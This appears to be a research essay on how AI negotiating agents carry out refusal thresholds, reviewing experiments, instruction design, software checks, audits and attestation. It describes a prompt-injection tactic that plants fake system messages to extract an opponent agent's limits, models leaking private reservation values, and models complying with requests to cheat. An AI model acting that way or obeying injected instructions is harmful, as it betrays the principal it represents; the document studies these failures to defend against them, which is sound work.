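Other experiments fit the same pattern. According to Fu and colleagues, Fabian Dvorak and coauthors found in 2025 that people offer less in the ultimatum game when a language model decides for the responder. Alexander Erlei and coauthors found in 2022 that many responders would rather face a human opponent than an autonomous AI, even if this cost them money. Some vendors may prefer to deal with a firm that sends a person.

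### How people take a refusal

The firm also needs to know how people react when an AI agent rejects their offers. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked whether people think it is appropriate for a machine to do so. They expected people to be less tolerant of rejection by a machine than by a human, since people tend to see machines as tools and punishing unfairness as a job for humans.

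A representative sample of 1,505 Americans read about an ultimatum game and rated how socially appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer from 0 to 10. In one version, both players were human. In another, a language model responded on behalf of a person, and in a third, a language model made the offer. Participants earned a bonus if one of their ratings, chosen at random, matched the most common answer, which encouraged them to report what they thought most people believed.

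Overall, people rated refusals by a language model about the same as refusals by a person. On a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), the model's refusals of offers between 0 and 3 scored 0.06 to 0.11 lower than a person's. None of these differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. If people hold machines to a stricter standard, it is probably only slightly stricter.

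Participants found it more acceptable to reject an offer of 6 or more out of 10 when it came from a language model than when it came from a person, but there was no clear difference for low offers. In a separate experiment with 1,153 people in Britain, participants thought it less appropriate for a language model than for a person to give someone 4 out of 10, or an equal share, when the recipient had no say. People seem to object more to machines deciding what others get than to machines refusing a bad deal.

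But nobody in these experiments lost money because of a refusal. A vendor who has just lost a sale may feel differently from someone rating a hypothetical case, especially if the vendor thinks the price was fair.

The Osaka experiment gives some evidence on how people react to refusals that cost them money. GPT-5.4 refused 41 of the students' 260 opening offers, although it would nearly always have earned more by accepting than it could from a counteroffer. When students refused offers from each other, 11 of 15 negotiations ended with no deal. With GPT-5.4 on one side, only 5 of the 62 negotiations that continued after a refusal by either side ended that way.

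Students may have taken refusals better from GPT-5.4 because it followed them with better offers, not because it was software. After refusing, it offered students about 58 points on average, while students who refused each other's offers then offered only 27. An agent with a firm threshold of 40 would be much less accommodating, and we can't tell from this experiment how people would respond to one.

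People seem to think an AI agent has about as much right as a person to refuse a poor offer. It is less clear whether they would concede as much to an agent as to a person after a refusal. The bigger difference is that people tend to offer an agent less to begin with, either because they expect it to accept or because they care less about what it gets.

This can cause an agent to lose more deals than a person with the same threshold. In Osaka, most opening offers to other students were between 40 and 49, but most offers to the AI were between 30 and 39. With a hidden threshold of 40, a human buyer would have accepted most offers, while an AI agent would have refused most. A firm that replaces its buyer with software and keeps the old limit could lose many more deals, unless vendors can see the limit before they make an offer.

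## Whether language-model negotiators carry out an instruction to refuse

The calculations so far assume that the agent follows its instructions. Suppose the firm tells a language model to pay no more than 970 for the licence, which is worth 1,000 to the firm. The model could fail in three ways. It might accept the vendor's offer of 990. It might turn down a price of 965, or haggle over it until the vendor ends the talks. Or it might reveal that the firm would still gain at 999, which would give the vendor a reason to hold out for more.

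Researchers have measured versions of all three mistakes, but mostly with other kinds of instruction. A limited search found no experiment that gives the same negotiating agent different refusal thresholds and records what it accepts and earns. The closest evidence concerns limits that protect a principal from losing money, and instructions to bargain aggressively. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer flagship models since these experiments, so current agents may perform better or worse than the rates below suggest.

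### Accepting an offer the agent should refuse

Liang and Xu told every agent to reject contracts that would lose money, so the weaker models that signed such contracts were breaking an instruction. With GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, 36.2 percent of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 20 percent for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, though all three are in the low tier. Unlike GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the six stronger models can reason through a problem before they answer.

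The three flagships, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, never made this mistake when they negotiated with copies of themselves. When they negotiated with each other, 3 of 1,440 contracts lost money, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

Many of the errors seem to have been bad arithmetic. Sellers only had to check that the payment covered their costs, and they signed bad contracts in 1.4 percent of negotiations. Buyers had to estimate their profit from uncertain demand, and they signed bad contracts in 5.1 percent. Refusal rules also differ in how much calculation they require. An agent told to "pay no more than 970" only has to compare two numbers. An agent told to "refuse less than 30 percent of the surplus" has to estimate the vendor's costs and work out a price from them, so it would probably make more mistakes.

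TERMS-Bench tests whether agents can leave without a deal when they should. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had 13 language models bargain over a price with a computer program, 1,800 times each. Each model had a private limit. In 1,200 of each model's negotiations, some prices were acceptable to both sides. In the other 600 there were none, and because the program never broke its limit, a model could make a deal only by breaking its own. The table shows seven of the models and two simple programs that moved a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer.

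| Agent | Made a deal when none was acceptable | Missed an acceptable deal | Negotiations with a serious rule violation | Average share of the surplus won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 1.8% | 0% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 61% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 4.9% | 1.3% | 69% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 60% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.17% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 60% |
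| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 47.8% | 0% | 19% |
| Program conceding 30% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 39% |
| Program conceding 1% | 0% | 7.8% | 0% | 27% |

Twelve of the 13 models never made a deal they should have refused, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one. This is the best evidence that recent models can hold to a numerical limit. A firm that gives its agent a maximum price of 970 and no other information about the licence's value is setting it almost the same task.

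In TERMS-Bench, breaking the limit always lost money, but an agent that knows the licence is worth 1,000 would also know that breaking a refusal rule to accept 990 would earn the firm 10. A helpful agent might therefore decide that the firm would prefer the deal. None of these experiments tested this case.

An agent can also weaken its limit without agreeing to a deal. The serious violations in the table include offers beyond the agent's own limit, which show the other side that the limit is negotiable. The models also varied in how often they ended the talks themselves when no deal was possible. When they didn't, the negotiation went on until the program walked away or the rounds ran out. A vendor who sees an agent keep talking after every refusal may reasonably expect it to give in.

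### How reliable the agent has to be

A refusal rule can still work if the agent makes some mistakes. Suppose the surplus is 100, the agent is told to refuse anything below 40, and the vendor knows that the agent wrongly accepts an offer of 10 with probability *e*. The vendor earns 90*e* on average by offering 10 and 60 by offering 40, so it should offer 40 unless *e* is more than two thirds. If the agent's error rate were as high as GPT-4o-mini's 36.2 percent, the vendor would still earn more by offering 40.

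But this assumes that the vendor has only one chance. Suppose it can offer 10 five times before offering 40, and the agent decides independently each time. If the agent wrongly accepts 20 percent of low offers, it will accept 10 at some point in 67 percent of negotiations, and the firm will earn about 20 on average instead of 40. If the error rate is only 1 percent, the firm will still earn about 38.5. An AI vendor can easily repeat an offer, so an error rate that looks tolerable for a single offer can defeat the instruction to refuse over a long negotiation.

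### Refusing an offer the agent should accept

Recent models rarely miss a deal that would benefit both sides. In TERMS-Bench, every model except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95 percent of the possible deals. In the main part of Liang and Xu's study, where every negotiation could have produced a profitable contract, flagship models always reached a deal, while middle-tier models failed 0.1 percent of the time and lowest-tier models 3.2 percent.

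GPT-4o-mini often signed contracts that lost money in Liang and Xu's study, whereas in TERMS-Bench it never broke its limit but missed almost half of the possible deals. One difference is that TERMS-Bench gave it the limit as a single number, while Liang and Xu's buyers had to calculate theirs. A firm therefore can't assume that an agent too lenient in one kind of negotiation will be too lenient in another.

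A newer model can also refuse too many offers. In Osaka, GPT-5.4 turned down 16 percent of students' opening offers, although nobody had told it to refuse unfair ones, and it nearly always lost by doing so. Adding a refusal rule to such a model could make it stricter than its owner intended.

High agreement rates can be a problem for a firm that wants its agent to refuse unfair offers. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself, the two copies always reached a deal, even though the seller got only about 9 percent of the surplus on average. A refusal rule is meant to reject offers that low. When GPT-5.2 negotiated with itself, the seller kept 62 percent.

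Results from two simple programs in TERMS-Bench suggest that stubbornness doesn't help a negotiator if the other side can't see a reason for it. The program that conceded only 1 percent at a time lost more deals than the one that conceded 30 percent, and it won a smaller share of the surplus in the deals it did close (30 percent, compared with 39). But the opposing program followed its own formula for conceding, and a vendor that understood the agent's rule might have responded differently.

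### Tough prompts in the MIT competition

In the MIT competition, Vaccaro and colleagues used GPT-4.5 to score each agent's prompt for warmth and for dominance, which they defined as being assertive and pressing one's own interests. More dominant agents reached fewer deals but got better terms in the deals they made. Warmer agents reached more deals and earned more overall, although they earned less per deal in negotiations over several issues.

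A party with very poor alternatives to a deal may keep negotiating even if the other side is cold or disrespectful, according to the MIT professor Jared Curhan, quoted in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

An agent with a refusal rule can still be warm, thanking the vendor and asking about its costs before declining 990. Warm agents in the competition asked more questions and expressed more gratitude, both of which were associated with reaching a deal. According to MIT Sloan, the overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to set its walk-away thresholds before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. Clear limits didn't prevent it from doing well, though its thresholds may not have been stricter than its reservation values.

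The competition took place in February 2025 and used models that are now well out of date. Its agents also met in one-off negotiations, so they couldn't earn a reputation for refusing.

### What Project Deal tested

Project Deal came closer to ordinary commerce. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each. Claude interviewed the employees, and their agents then negotiated over more than 500 items in four parallel markets. Only one market was real, and its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000 in total. In two markets, including the real one, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

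People with Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more on average and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less, in a market where the average price was about 20 dollars. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for 65 dollars, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for 38.

The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets preferred their results with Haiku. A principal who looks only at the deals may not notice that their agent is accepting poor offers.

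Some participants asked for an aggressive agent. One told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". In results published in April 2026, such instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than other buyers, also not a significant difference.

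Telling an agent to be tough may still be useful if the instruction sets a threshold rather than an aggressive style. An instruction to lowball affects the opening offer, while a threshold affects which final offer the agent will accept. An agent told to lowball may offer $5 for a lamp and then pay the full $15, while one with a threshold may open politely at $10 and refuse to go above $12.

The other agents also couldn't see these instructions, so even a real threshold would have had little chance to bring better offers.

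The estimates are also consistent with a useful effect. Anthropic's p-value for buyers implies a margin of error of about $4 either way, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as $3 on items with a median price of $12. Anthropic also didn't assign aggressive agents at random. Claude judged from the interviews who had asked for one, so aggressive and gentle participants may have differed in other ways.

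Anthropic doubts that poor instruction-following explains the result, because Claude sometimes followed instructions very well. One employee wanted an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck, and Claude kept up the act throughout. But an agent that follows instructions about tone may still fail to refuse a tempting offer. Sellers in Project Deal also gave minimum prices, which are much closer to thresholds for refusing an offer. Anthropic used these to measure how much of the range between the minimum and the asking price each agent captured, not to test whether a higher minimum would earn more.

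### An instruction that both sides can see

One kind of instruction greatly changed how agents divided the surplus. Liang and Xu told both agents in each pair how much value a deal would lose for each side with every round of delay. When the deal lost 60 percent of its value per round for the buyer and only 10 percent for the seller, buyers got 40 percent of the surplus. When they reversed these numbers, buyers got 71 percent. These settings accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in the division, far more than the strength of the model did.

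Liang and Xu point out that a firm can choose how patient its agent acts, regardless of how much delay would hurt the firm. An agent gets better terms when the other side believes it is patient, much as an agent with a visible threshold should. The comparison isn't exact, because the patience settings changed how much the agents thought a delayed deal was worth, while a refusal rule forbids some deals outright.

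The agents also shared the surplus more equally than the theory predicts, which is 13 percent for impatient buyers and 91 percent for patient ones. If a vendor's AI agent already tends towards an even split, a threshold of 30 or 40 may add little. A threshold of 70 would go against that tendency, and we can't tell from Liang and Xu's results whether the vendor's agent would give in or walk away.

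### Revealing the limit

An agent that reveals its threshold may do no harm, since a visible threshold can raise a low offer, as it did in Jena. The firm loses only if the vendor was planning to offer more than the threshold. Revealing the reservation value is more dangerous, because the vendor then knows the firm would still gain from a deal at 990 and has a reason to hold out for it.

Some models have given away their reservation value despite instructions to keep it private. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models each negotiate the sale of a house 100 times. The seller would lose money below $225,000 and the buyer above $235,000. Shah and colleagues report that GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini often revealed their lowest price early when selling, but give no exact rate.

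| Negotiators | Median price when they could talk freely | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| People | 230,000 | 5,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 228,500 | 3,500 |
| o4-mini | 226,300 | 1,300 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 225,000 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225,000 | 0 |

Leaks can't fully explain these prices. Shah and colleagues did not single out GPT-4o-mini sellers for revealing their limit in free conversation, yet those sellers did as badly as GPT-4.1-mini sellers. Both models were already small and inexpensive by the standards of late 2025, and newer ones may reveal their limits less often. Still, at the median price, the sellers were no better off than with no deal, which is the kind of outcome a refusal rule is meant to prevent.

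An opponent can also trick an agent into revealing its limit. Inject+Voss, an entrant in the MIT competition, used prompt injection, in which an outsider slips instructions into the text that a model reads. It sent messages that looked like system instructions and asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one. It promised that the other side wouldn't see the answer. When the other agent later proposed worse terms than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept them.

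Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12 percent for how satisfied the other agents were. The competition doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in general, and the models are old. The effect of an attack on a refusal rule would depend largely on what the agent revealed. A vendor might even be more likely to believe a threshold it thinks it tricked the agent into revealing than one the agent announces, at least until firms start planting false answers.

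### Opening offers and pressure

Even if an agent keeps its limit secret, the other side's first offer can influence where it settles. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate with copies of themselves over items with varying costs and values. The seller always made the first offer. The rank correlation between opening offer and final price was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean that higher opening offers always went with higher final prices. Sellers also tended to open at round numbers such as 50, whatever the item had cost them.

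In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) similarly found that when Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car deal, including price, delivery and warranty, the final agreement depended much more on the first price mentioned than on what the two sides valued. A firm's threshold could limit the damage from a vendor's high opening price, but only if the agent treats the threshold as fixed even as the opening price influences the rest of the deal.

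Cosentino and colleagues also told some agents what the other side cared about most. When only the seller had this information, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The seller understood what the buyer wanted but often conceded it without getting enough in return. An AI vendor that learns a firm's threshold might therefore readily meet it, although the experiment involved preferences rather than binding limits.

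In another part of the experiment, the researchers required agents to write down, before each offer, what they would concede and what they would demand in return. Individual offers then looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. An agent may likewise explain a refusal rule correctly in its reasoning and still fail to follow it several rounds later, so its stated plans are not a reliable way to judge it.

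The tone of the conversation matters too. In TERMS-Bench, all 13 models won less of the surplus when the program's messages revealed its mood and intentions than when they revealed little, even though the extra information should have helped. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the models to concede too much, while pressure made their behaviour brittle. A vendor that can't change a firm's rule may still be able to talk the firm's agent out of applying it.

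### What models refuse in the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game is the simplest test of a refusal rule, because the agent can only accept or refuse. Most ultimatum-game experiments on language models measure the models' default behaviour. The review *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that in several studies, models rejected low offers, as people do, unless researchers explicitly told them to act as purely rational maximisers. The results varied with the model and the prompt. A firm that tells its agent only to make as much money as possible may therefore cause it to accept low offers it would otherwise have refused.

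Some models accept very unequal divisions. Ríos and colleagues also ran a multi-round version of the game, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro earned an average of 83.35 as the proposer against GPT-4.1 mini. If the models were dividing 100, as is usual in this game, GPT-4.1 mini got less than 17 on average.

Asking for a selfish agent may also be the wrong way to get one that refuses low offers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, identified patterns of activity inside the small model Llama-3.1-8B that distinguished generous choices from selfish ones. When they pushed this activity towards generosity during the ultimatum game, the smallest offer the model would accept rose, and when they pushed it towards selfishness, that minimum fell. The result may not hold for other models, and a prompt might have a different effect because the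 researchers changed the model's internal activity rather than its instructions.

Default refusals can also depend on factors unrelated to the offer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most reasoning models refused unfair offers more often after researchers induced sadness or disgust in them. People show a similar pattern. A principal who wants a model to answer the same offer the same way every time can't rely on its general sense of fairness.

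Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*. They asked 40 agents running on Llama-3.3-70B, another older model, whether they would accept offers of between 10 and 100 tokens out of 100. They compared the agents' normal behaviour with their behaviour when a prompt gave them an altruistic personality, and when the model's internal activity was changed directly. Across this game and three other tasks, the internal changes often had more effect than a basic personality prompt, but the difference narrowed when the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

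However, an altruistic personality doesn't specify which offers an agent should refuse. Fan and colleagues also fixed the offers beforehand, so a stricter agent could only lose tokens, because there was no proposer who might have offered more.

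## Writing the instruction and auditing it

An owner who tells an agent "do not accept unfair offers" leaves it to decide what fair means, where to find the vendor's costs and what to do after a refusal. Two agents given this instruction could treat the same price differently, and the owner couldn't show afterwards that either had disobeyed. A usable instruction settles these questions before the negotiation starts.

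### A complete rule for one contract

The table shows the order written as a rule for the licence in the earlier examples. The licence is worth 1,000 a year to the firm, and the purchasing team estimates that it costs the vendor 900 to supply. The firm wants at least 30 percent of the surplus.

| What the rule has to settle | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Fairness measure | The firm's gain as a share of the surplus: (1,000 − price) ÷ (1,000 − vendor's estimated cost). |
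| Data source | The purchasing team's own cost estimate, no more than six months old. |
| Threshold | 30 percent, which the team converts into a maximum price of 970. The agent receives only this price. |
| Missing information | Without a current estimate, the team sets no fairness limit, and the maximum price is 1,000. |
| Counter-offer | If the vendor asks for more than 970, propose 950. If it still wants more than 970, explain that 970 is the limit and offer that. |
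| Repeated refusals | After refusing three prices, end the negotiation and don't reopen it for 30 days. If more than a fifth of a month's negotiations end this way, the team checks its estimates. |
| Forbidden acts | Never invent a rival quote, a budget or an instruction. Never threaten anything beyond not buying. Never agree to more than 970, even informally. |
| Cases for a person | The vendor offers documents showing higher costs, the price looks like a typing error, or the firm would have to stop work without the licence. |

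The purchasing team does the arithmetic because models stick to a number they are given more reliably than to one they must work out. Models also need the facts required to apply a rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a test in which models had an organisation's rules in their prompts but lacked the facts to apply them. The rules cut violations in risky cases only from 95.3 to 40.7 percent. An agent told to insist on 30 percent of the surplus would face the same problem if it had no cost estimate.

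If the agent falls back on 1,000, the firm will sometimes accept a poor price. But if the agent had no estimate and still refused anything above 970, it could turn down a vendor whose costs really are 980.

The rest of the prompt should not undermine the refusal rule. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026) tested a model as a freight broker in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*. They told it never to exceed a maximum rate, but also that "Losing a load costs more than paying a slightly higher rate." That advice makes sense when the maximum is the reservation value and the model bargains below it. But in a prompt with a refusal rule, it gives the agent a reason to accept 990.

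Ordinary software should count the refusals, because a model may lose track or keep talking. The experiments in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) used fixed stop rules, which ended one kind of negotiation at the fourth turn and another at the third message.

### Vague goals and cheating

Explicit limits also make it harder for an owner to profit from dishonesty without asking for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 597 people roll a die in private and earn more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and about 95 percent of them were honest. The others delegated the reports to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they gave their instructions:

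- When people had to state which number the machine should report for each roll, about 75 percent asked for honest reports.
- When they chose a set of examples to train it, about 50 percent did.
- When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 percent chose full accuracy.

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results. Köbis and colleagues think the dial let people benefit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. Similarly, an owner who tells an agent to "get the best price you can" may enjoy a discount won with an invented rival quote without having asked for the lie. Writing a specific ban forces the owner to decide whether to allow cheating, although a quarter of the people who wrote explicit rules still asked for it.

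The agents usually complied when people asked for full cheating. Llama 3.3 did so 79 percent of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98 percent. These models are now well out of date, and newer ones may refuse more often. Of the warnings Köbis and colleagues compared, the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about honesty worked less well. This is why the rule above names the lies an agent might tell about quotes, budgets and instructions.

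### Who may overrule the agent

A vendor who expects a manager to overrule the agent will hold out for better terms. But the firm must keep some human control, because its cost estimate may be wrong or the agent may malfunction.

Most human control doesn't weaken the rule. A manager's power to stop a purchase or end the talks at any time gives the vendor no reason to hold out. The commitment weakens only if the manager can accept 990 after the agent has refused it. The responders in Jena had a similar arrangement, since they could raise a visible threshold but not lower it.

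The firm can keep some power to accept by letting a manager review one refused offer, as long as the negotiation ends if the manager doesn't approve it. A vendor that insists on 990 then earns 90 with approval and nothing without it, while a price of 970 would earn it 70 for certain. Insisting earns more on average only if the chance of approval is above 78 percent. But if the vendor can return to 970 after a failed review, it risks almost nothing by trying 990 first.

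Another design lets managers change the limit whenever they like, but the change applies only to negotiations that start at least 30 days later. The vendor then gains nothing in the current deal by complaining to a manager. But the firm also can't correct a bad estimate in time to save that deal.

A third option is to allow exceptions only for the cases in the table, with approval from somebody outside the purchasing team. This protects the firm in an emergency, but it gives vendors a reason to claim an emergency or produce doubtful cost documents. The delay is probably better for small purchases, where a lost deal does little damage. The firm should allow exceptions for anything it can't operate without, even though this weakens its commitment.

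Whichever design it chooses, the firm should record each exception. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a system in which every action an agent signs carries one mark if it falls within the agent's written authority and another if a person approved that particular action. The firm could use these marks to show vendors how rarely it makes exceptions.

Another risk is that a user changes the limit during a negotiation and the agent still accepts an offer that meets only the old one. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models as agents for simulated consumers, who sometimes raised their minimum at the third turn. 13 percent of the agreements the agents made after such a change met only the old minimum.

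### A prompt or a check in software

A rule in a prompt works only if the model follows it. The alternative is to put a check in ordinary software between the model and the tool that signs contracts. The check blocks any price above 970, even if the model has accepted it.

Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to make it break a company's rules, for example by transferring more than a permitted amount. It carried out a forbidden action in more than 98 percent of these cases without the rules in its prompt, and in 13 to 15 percent with them. With the rules, it also refused about 9 percent of legitimate requests. Violations should be rarer when nobody is trying to cause them, but they still occur. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports that an AI judge found violations in 9.7 percent of a standard set of customer-service tasks, and in 5.1 to 7.6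 percent for the three larger models.

An owner may not notice these violations. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a simulated airline booking system whose tools did not block forbidden changes. With GPT-4o-mini, 78 percent of failures left the records wrong but produced no error message. Adding four software checks raised the share of tasks the model completed correctly from 29.6 to 42.0 percent.

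Nearly all of that gain came from one check, which was right all 161 times it blocked something. Another was right only 5 percent of the time. A firm therefore has to test its checks as well as its agent. It also has to decide what happens when a check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the action go ahead, but for a refusal rule, sending the contract to a person would be safer, since a vendor might otherwise profit by submitting a file that makes the check fail.

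The check should read the price from the contract itself, because an agent that has misread 990 as 960 could pass the wrong number to the check. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a check that relies only on tool results and user messages, never on the model's own claims. The firm should also state in its terms that only a signed order is binding, because a check on the signing tool won't stop the agent from writing "we accept 990" in a message.

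Messages are the main weakness of this approach. A software check that Liu added to one model stopped nearly all unauthorised deals but did nothing to stop the model from revealing private information. A simple comparison of numbers cannot catch a threat or an invented quote. A second model could look for them but would also miss some. The model that Shang and colleagues trained to check actions still allowed forbidden ones in about 8 percent of the cases designed to cause violations.

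A firm can go further and take all pricing decisions away from the model. Nguyen and colleagues used a formula to set every offer and decide what to accept, so a language model was needed only to word the messages. The formula reached agreement about as often as a 20-billion-parameter model that set its own prices (64 percent of negotiations versus 70 percent) and saved slightly more in the deals it made. Because the formula never processed the text of the other side's messages, instructions hidden in them couldn't change a price.

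Training can also improve compliance. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), penalties during training reduced a small model's rate of rule violations from 43.3 to 1.3 percent. The rules covered message format as well as minimum price, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model sold below its minimum price. A software check is a simpler way to enforce a maximum price, and it allows no violations.

### Testing the agent with planted offers

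To audit the agent, the firm plants offers whose correct answer it already knows. It should first run the test with the software check off, to see what the model does by itself, and then repeat it with the check on.

The firm first builds a scripted vendor. It can follow TERMS-Bench, which uses a program to set each price and decision and then a language model to put them into words. This lets the auditor make the same offer of 990 sound friendly, rushed or offended. The offers should arrive through the same channel as real ones, in case the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

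Next, the auditor makes final offers at prices from perhaps 930 to 1,010, including several close to the limit, such as 969, 970 and 971. The auditor then plots the share of offers the agent accepts at each price. The line should stay at 100 percent up to 970 and then drop straight to zero. Other shapes help locate the fault. If the drop comes at 1,000, the agent has probably found the firm's reservation value in another document. A gradual slope around 970 suggests that the agent treats the limit as a target. If it accepts 5 percent of offers at every price above 970, the lapses have little to do with price.

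The auditor then repeats the test with different wordings of the instruction and different kinds of pressure. Liu tested every situation with six hostile tactics and one cooperative version, keeping the agent's prompt identical. Instructions hidden in the other side's messages had the largest effect, raising the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points. Requests for private information raised it by 4 points, while false deadlines and invented legal limits had no clear effect. Liu used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the strongest commercial models may respond differently.

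The number of trials depends on how rare a violation the firm wants to detect. If an agent accepts an offer above the limit 5 percent of the time, the chance that it commits no violations in *n* independent trials is 0.95ⁿ. That chance first falls below 5 percent at *n* = 59. An agent that completes 59 trials without a violation therefore probably has a violation rate below 5 percent. The table shows the trials needed for the same 95 percent confidence at other rates.

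| Violation rate to rule out | Trials needed with no violations | Trials needed with at most one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* used 30 trials in each condition of its experiments. A test of that size would miss an agent that breaks the rule 5 percent of the time about one time in five. But a strict test can also fail a good agent. An agent that breaks the rule only 1 percent of the time has a 45 percent chance of failing a test that allows no violations in 59 trials. If the firm runs 93 trials and allows one violation, that chance falls to 24 percent.

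These numbers apply to each condition. If the agent lapses only when a message contains hidden instructions, the auditor needs 59 trials with such messages. Testing three prices above the limit under seven tactics would take 1,239 negotiations, which is practical when both negotiators are software. Each trial needs a fresh conversation with the model's usual randomness, since replaying one transcript with the randomness off would mostly repeat the same answer. The auditor should count each whole negotiation as one trial, because an agent that refuses 990 twice and then accepts it has broken the rule.

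Finally, someone has to read the transcripts of apparent failures. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports that an automatic log reader marked 3 of 30 negotiations as failed, but in two of those three the agents had clearly agreed in words the program didn't recognise. The study also found that two models behaved very differently under identical auction rules. A firm should therefore repeat the audit whenever it changes the model, even if the instruction stays the same.

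### Comparing live negotiations with the rule

Once the agent is in use, the firm can use software to compare every signed price with the limit that applied that day. It should also look for negotiations that wrongly ended without a deal even though the vendor had offered 970 or less.

Checking for lies, threats and leaks requires reading messages, so a sample makes sense here. If the firm reads 59 negotiations chosen at random and finds no false claims, it can again be 95 percent confident that such claims occur in fewer than 5 percent of negotiations.

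A log with no violations doesn't prove that the agent still follows the rule. If the rule works, vendors will rarely ask for more than 970, so the agent will seldom face an offer it should reject. The firm should keep planting a few offers above the limit.

It should also run these tests itself or hire someone independent to do so. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) warns about "shadow principals", such as platforms and advertisers, whose interests may influence an agent without its user knowing. For example, a marketplace that earns a commission on every sale would profit from supplying buyers with agents that rarely refuse an offer.

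### Proving the rule to the vendor

The audit provides the firm with evidence that its agent follows the rule. The vendor has little reason to believe that the agent it faces will do so, because the firm ran the tests and could use a different agent tomorrow. Several technologies can give the vendor better evidence, though none gives complete assurance.

One option is a signed mandate, a digital document that sets out what an agent may do. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a buyer signs constraints, and the seller's software checks the purchase against them. According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026), Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. If the firm put a maximum price of 970 into such a mandate, the vendor could verify that the agent had no authority to pay 990.

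However, the vendor couldn't verify that the firm would never sign a second mandate with a higher limit. AP2 lets an agent present another mandate once it has a receipt showing that the seller rejected the previous one. The agent also normally presents the mandate only after putting together a purchase, which is too late to influence the vendor's offer, so a firm that wants a better offer would have to show the mandate earlier. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's authority against its organisation's current records at every step. This would reveal a cancelled mandate, but not a more generous one that the firm might issue later.

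Secure hardware can prove more about the agent itself. Some chips have a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that such a chip can prove to outsiders that a specific program is running inside it, which engineers call remote attestation. If the program is a short check that blocks prices above 970, the vendor can read it and confirm that it contains no exceptions. If the rule is only in a prompt, the vendor can confirm what the prompt contains but not that the model will follow it. Attestation also can't stop the firm from bypassing the agent and having a person accept 990.

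The hardware isn't perfectly secure either. The design in *zk-Agreements* (2025) assumes that nobody physically tampers with the chip, but a firm that owns the machine could. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) suggest spreading a secret across several hardware providers so that no single one can steal it. In their model, this protects secrets only up to a certain value, which depends on the chance of detection and the penalty. By the same logic, somebody might attack the hardware for a contract worth millions, but probably not to gain 20 on a licence.

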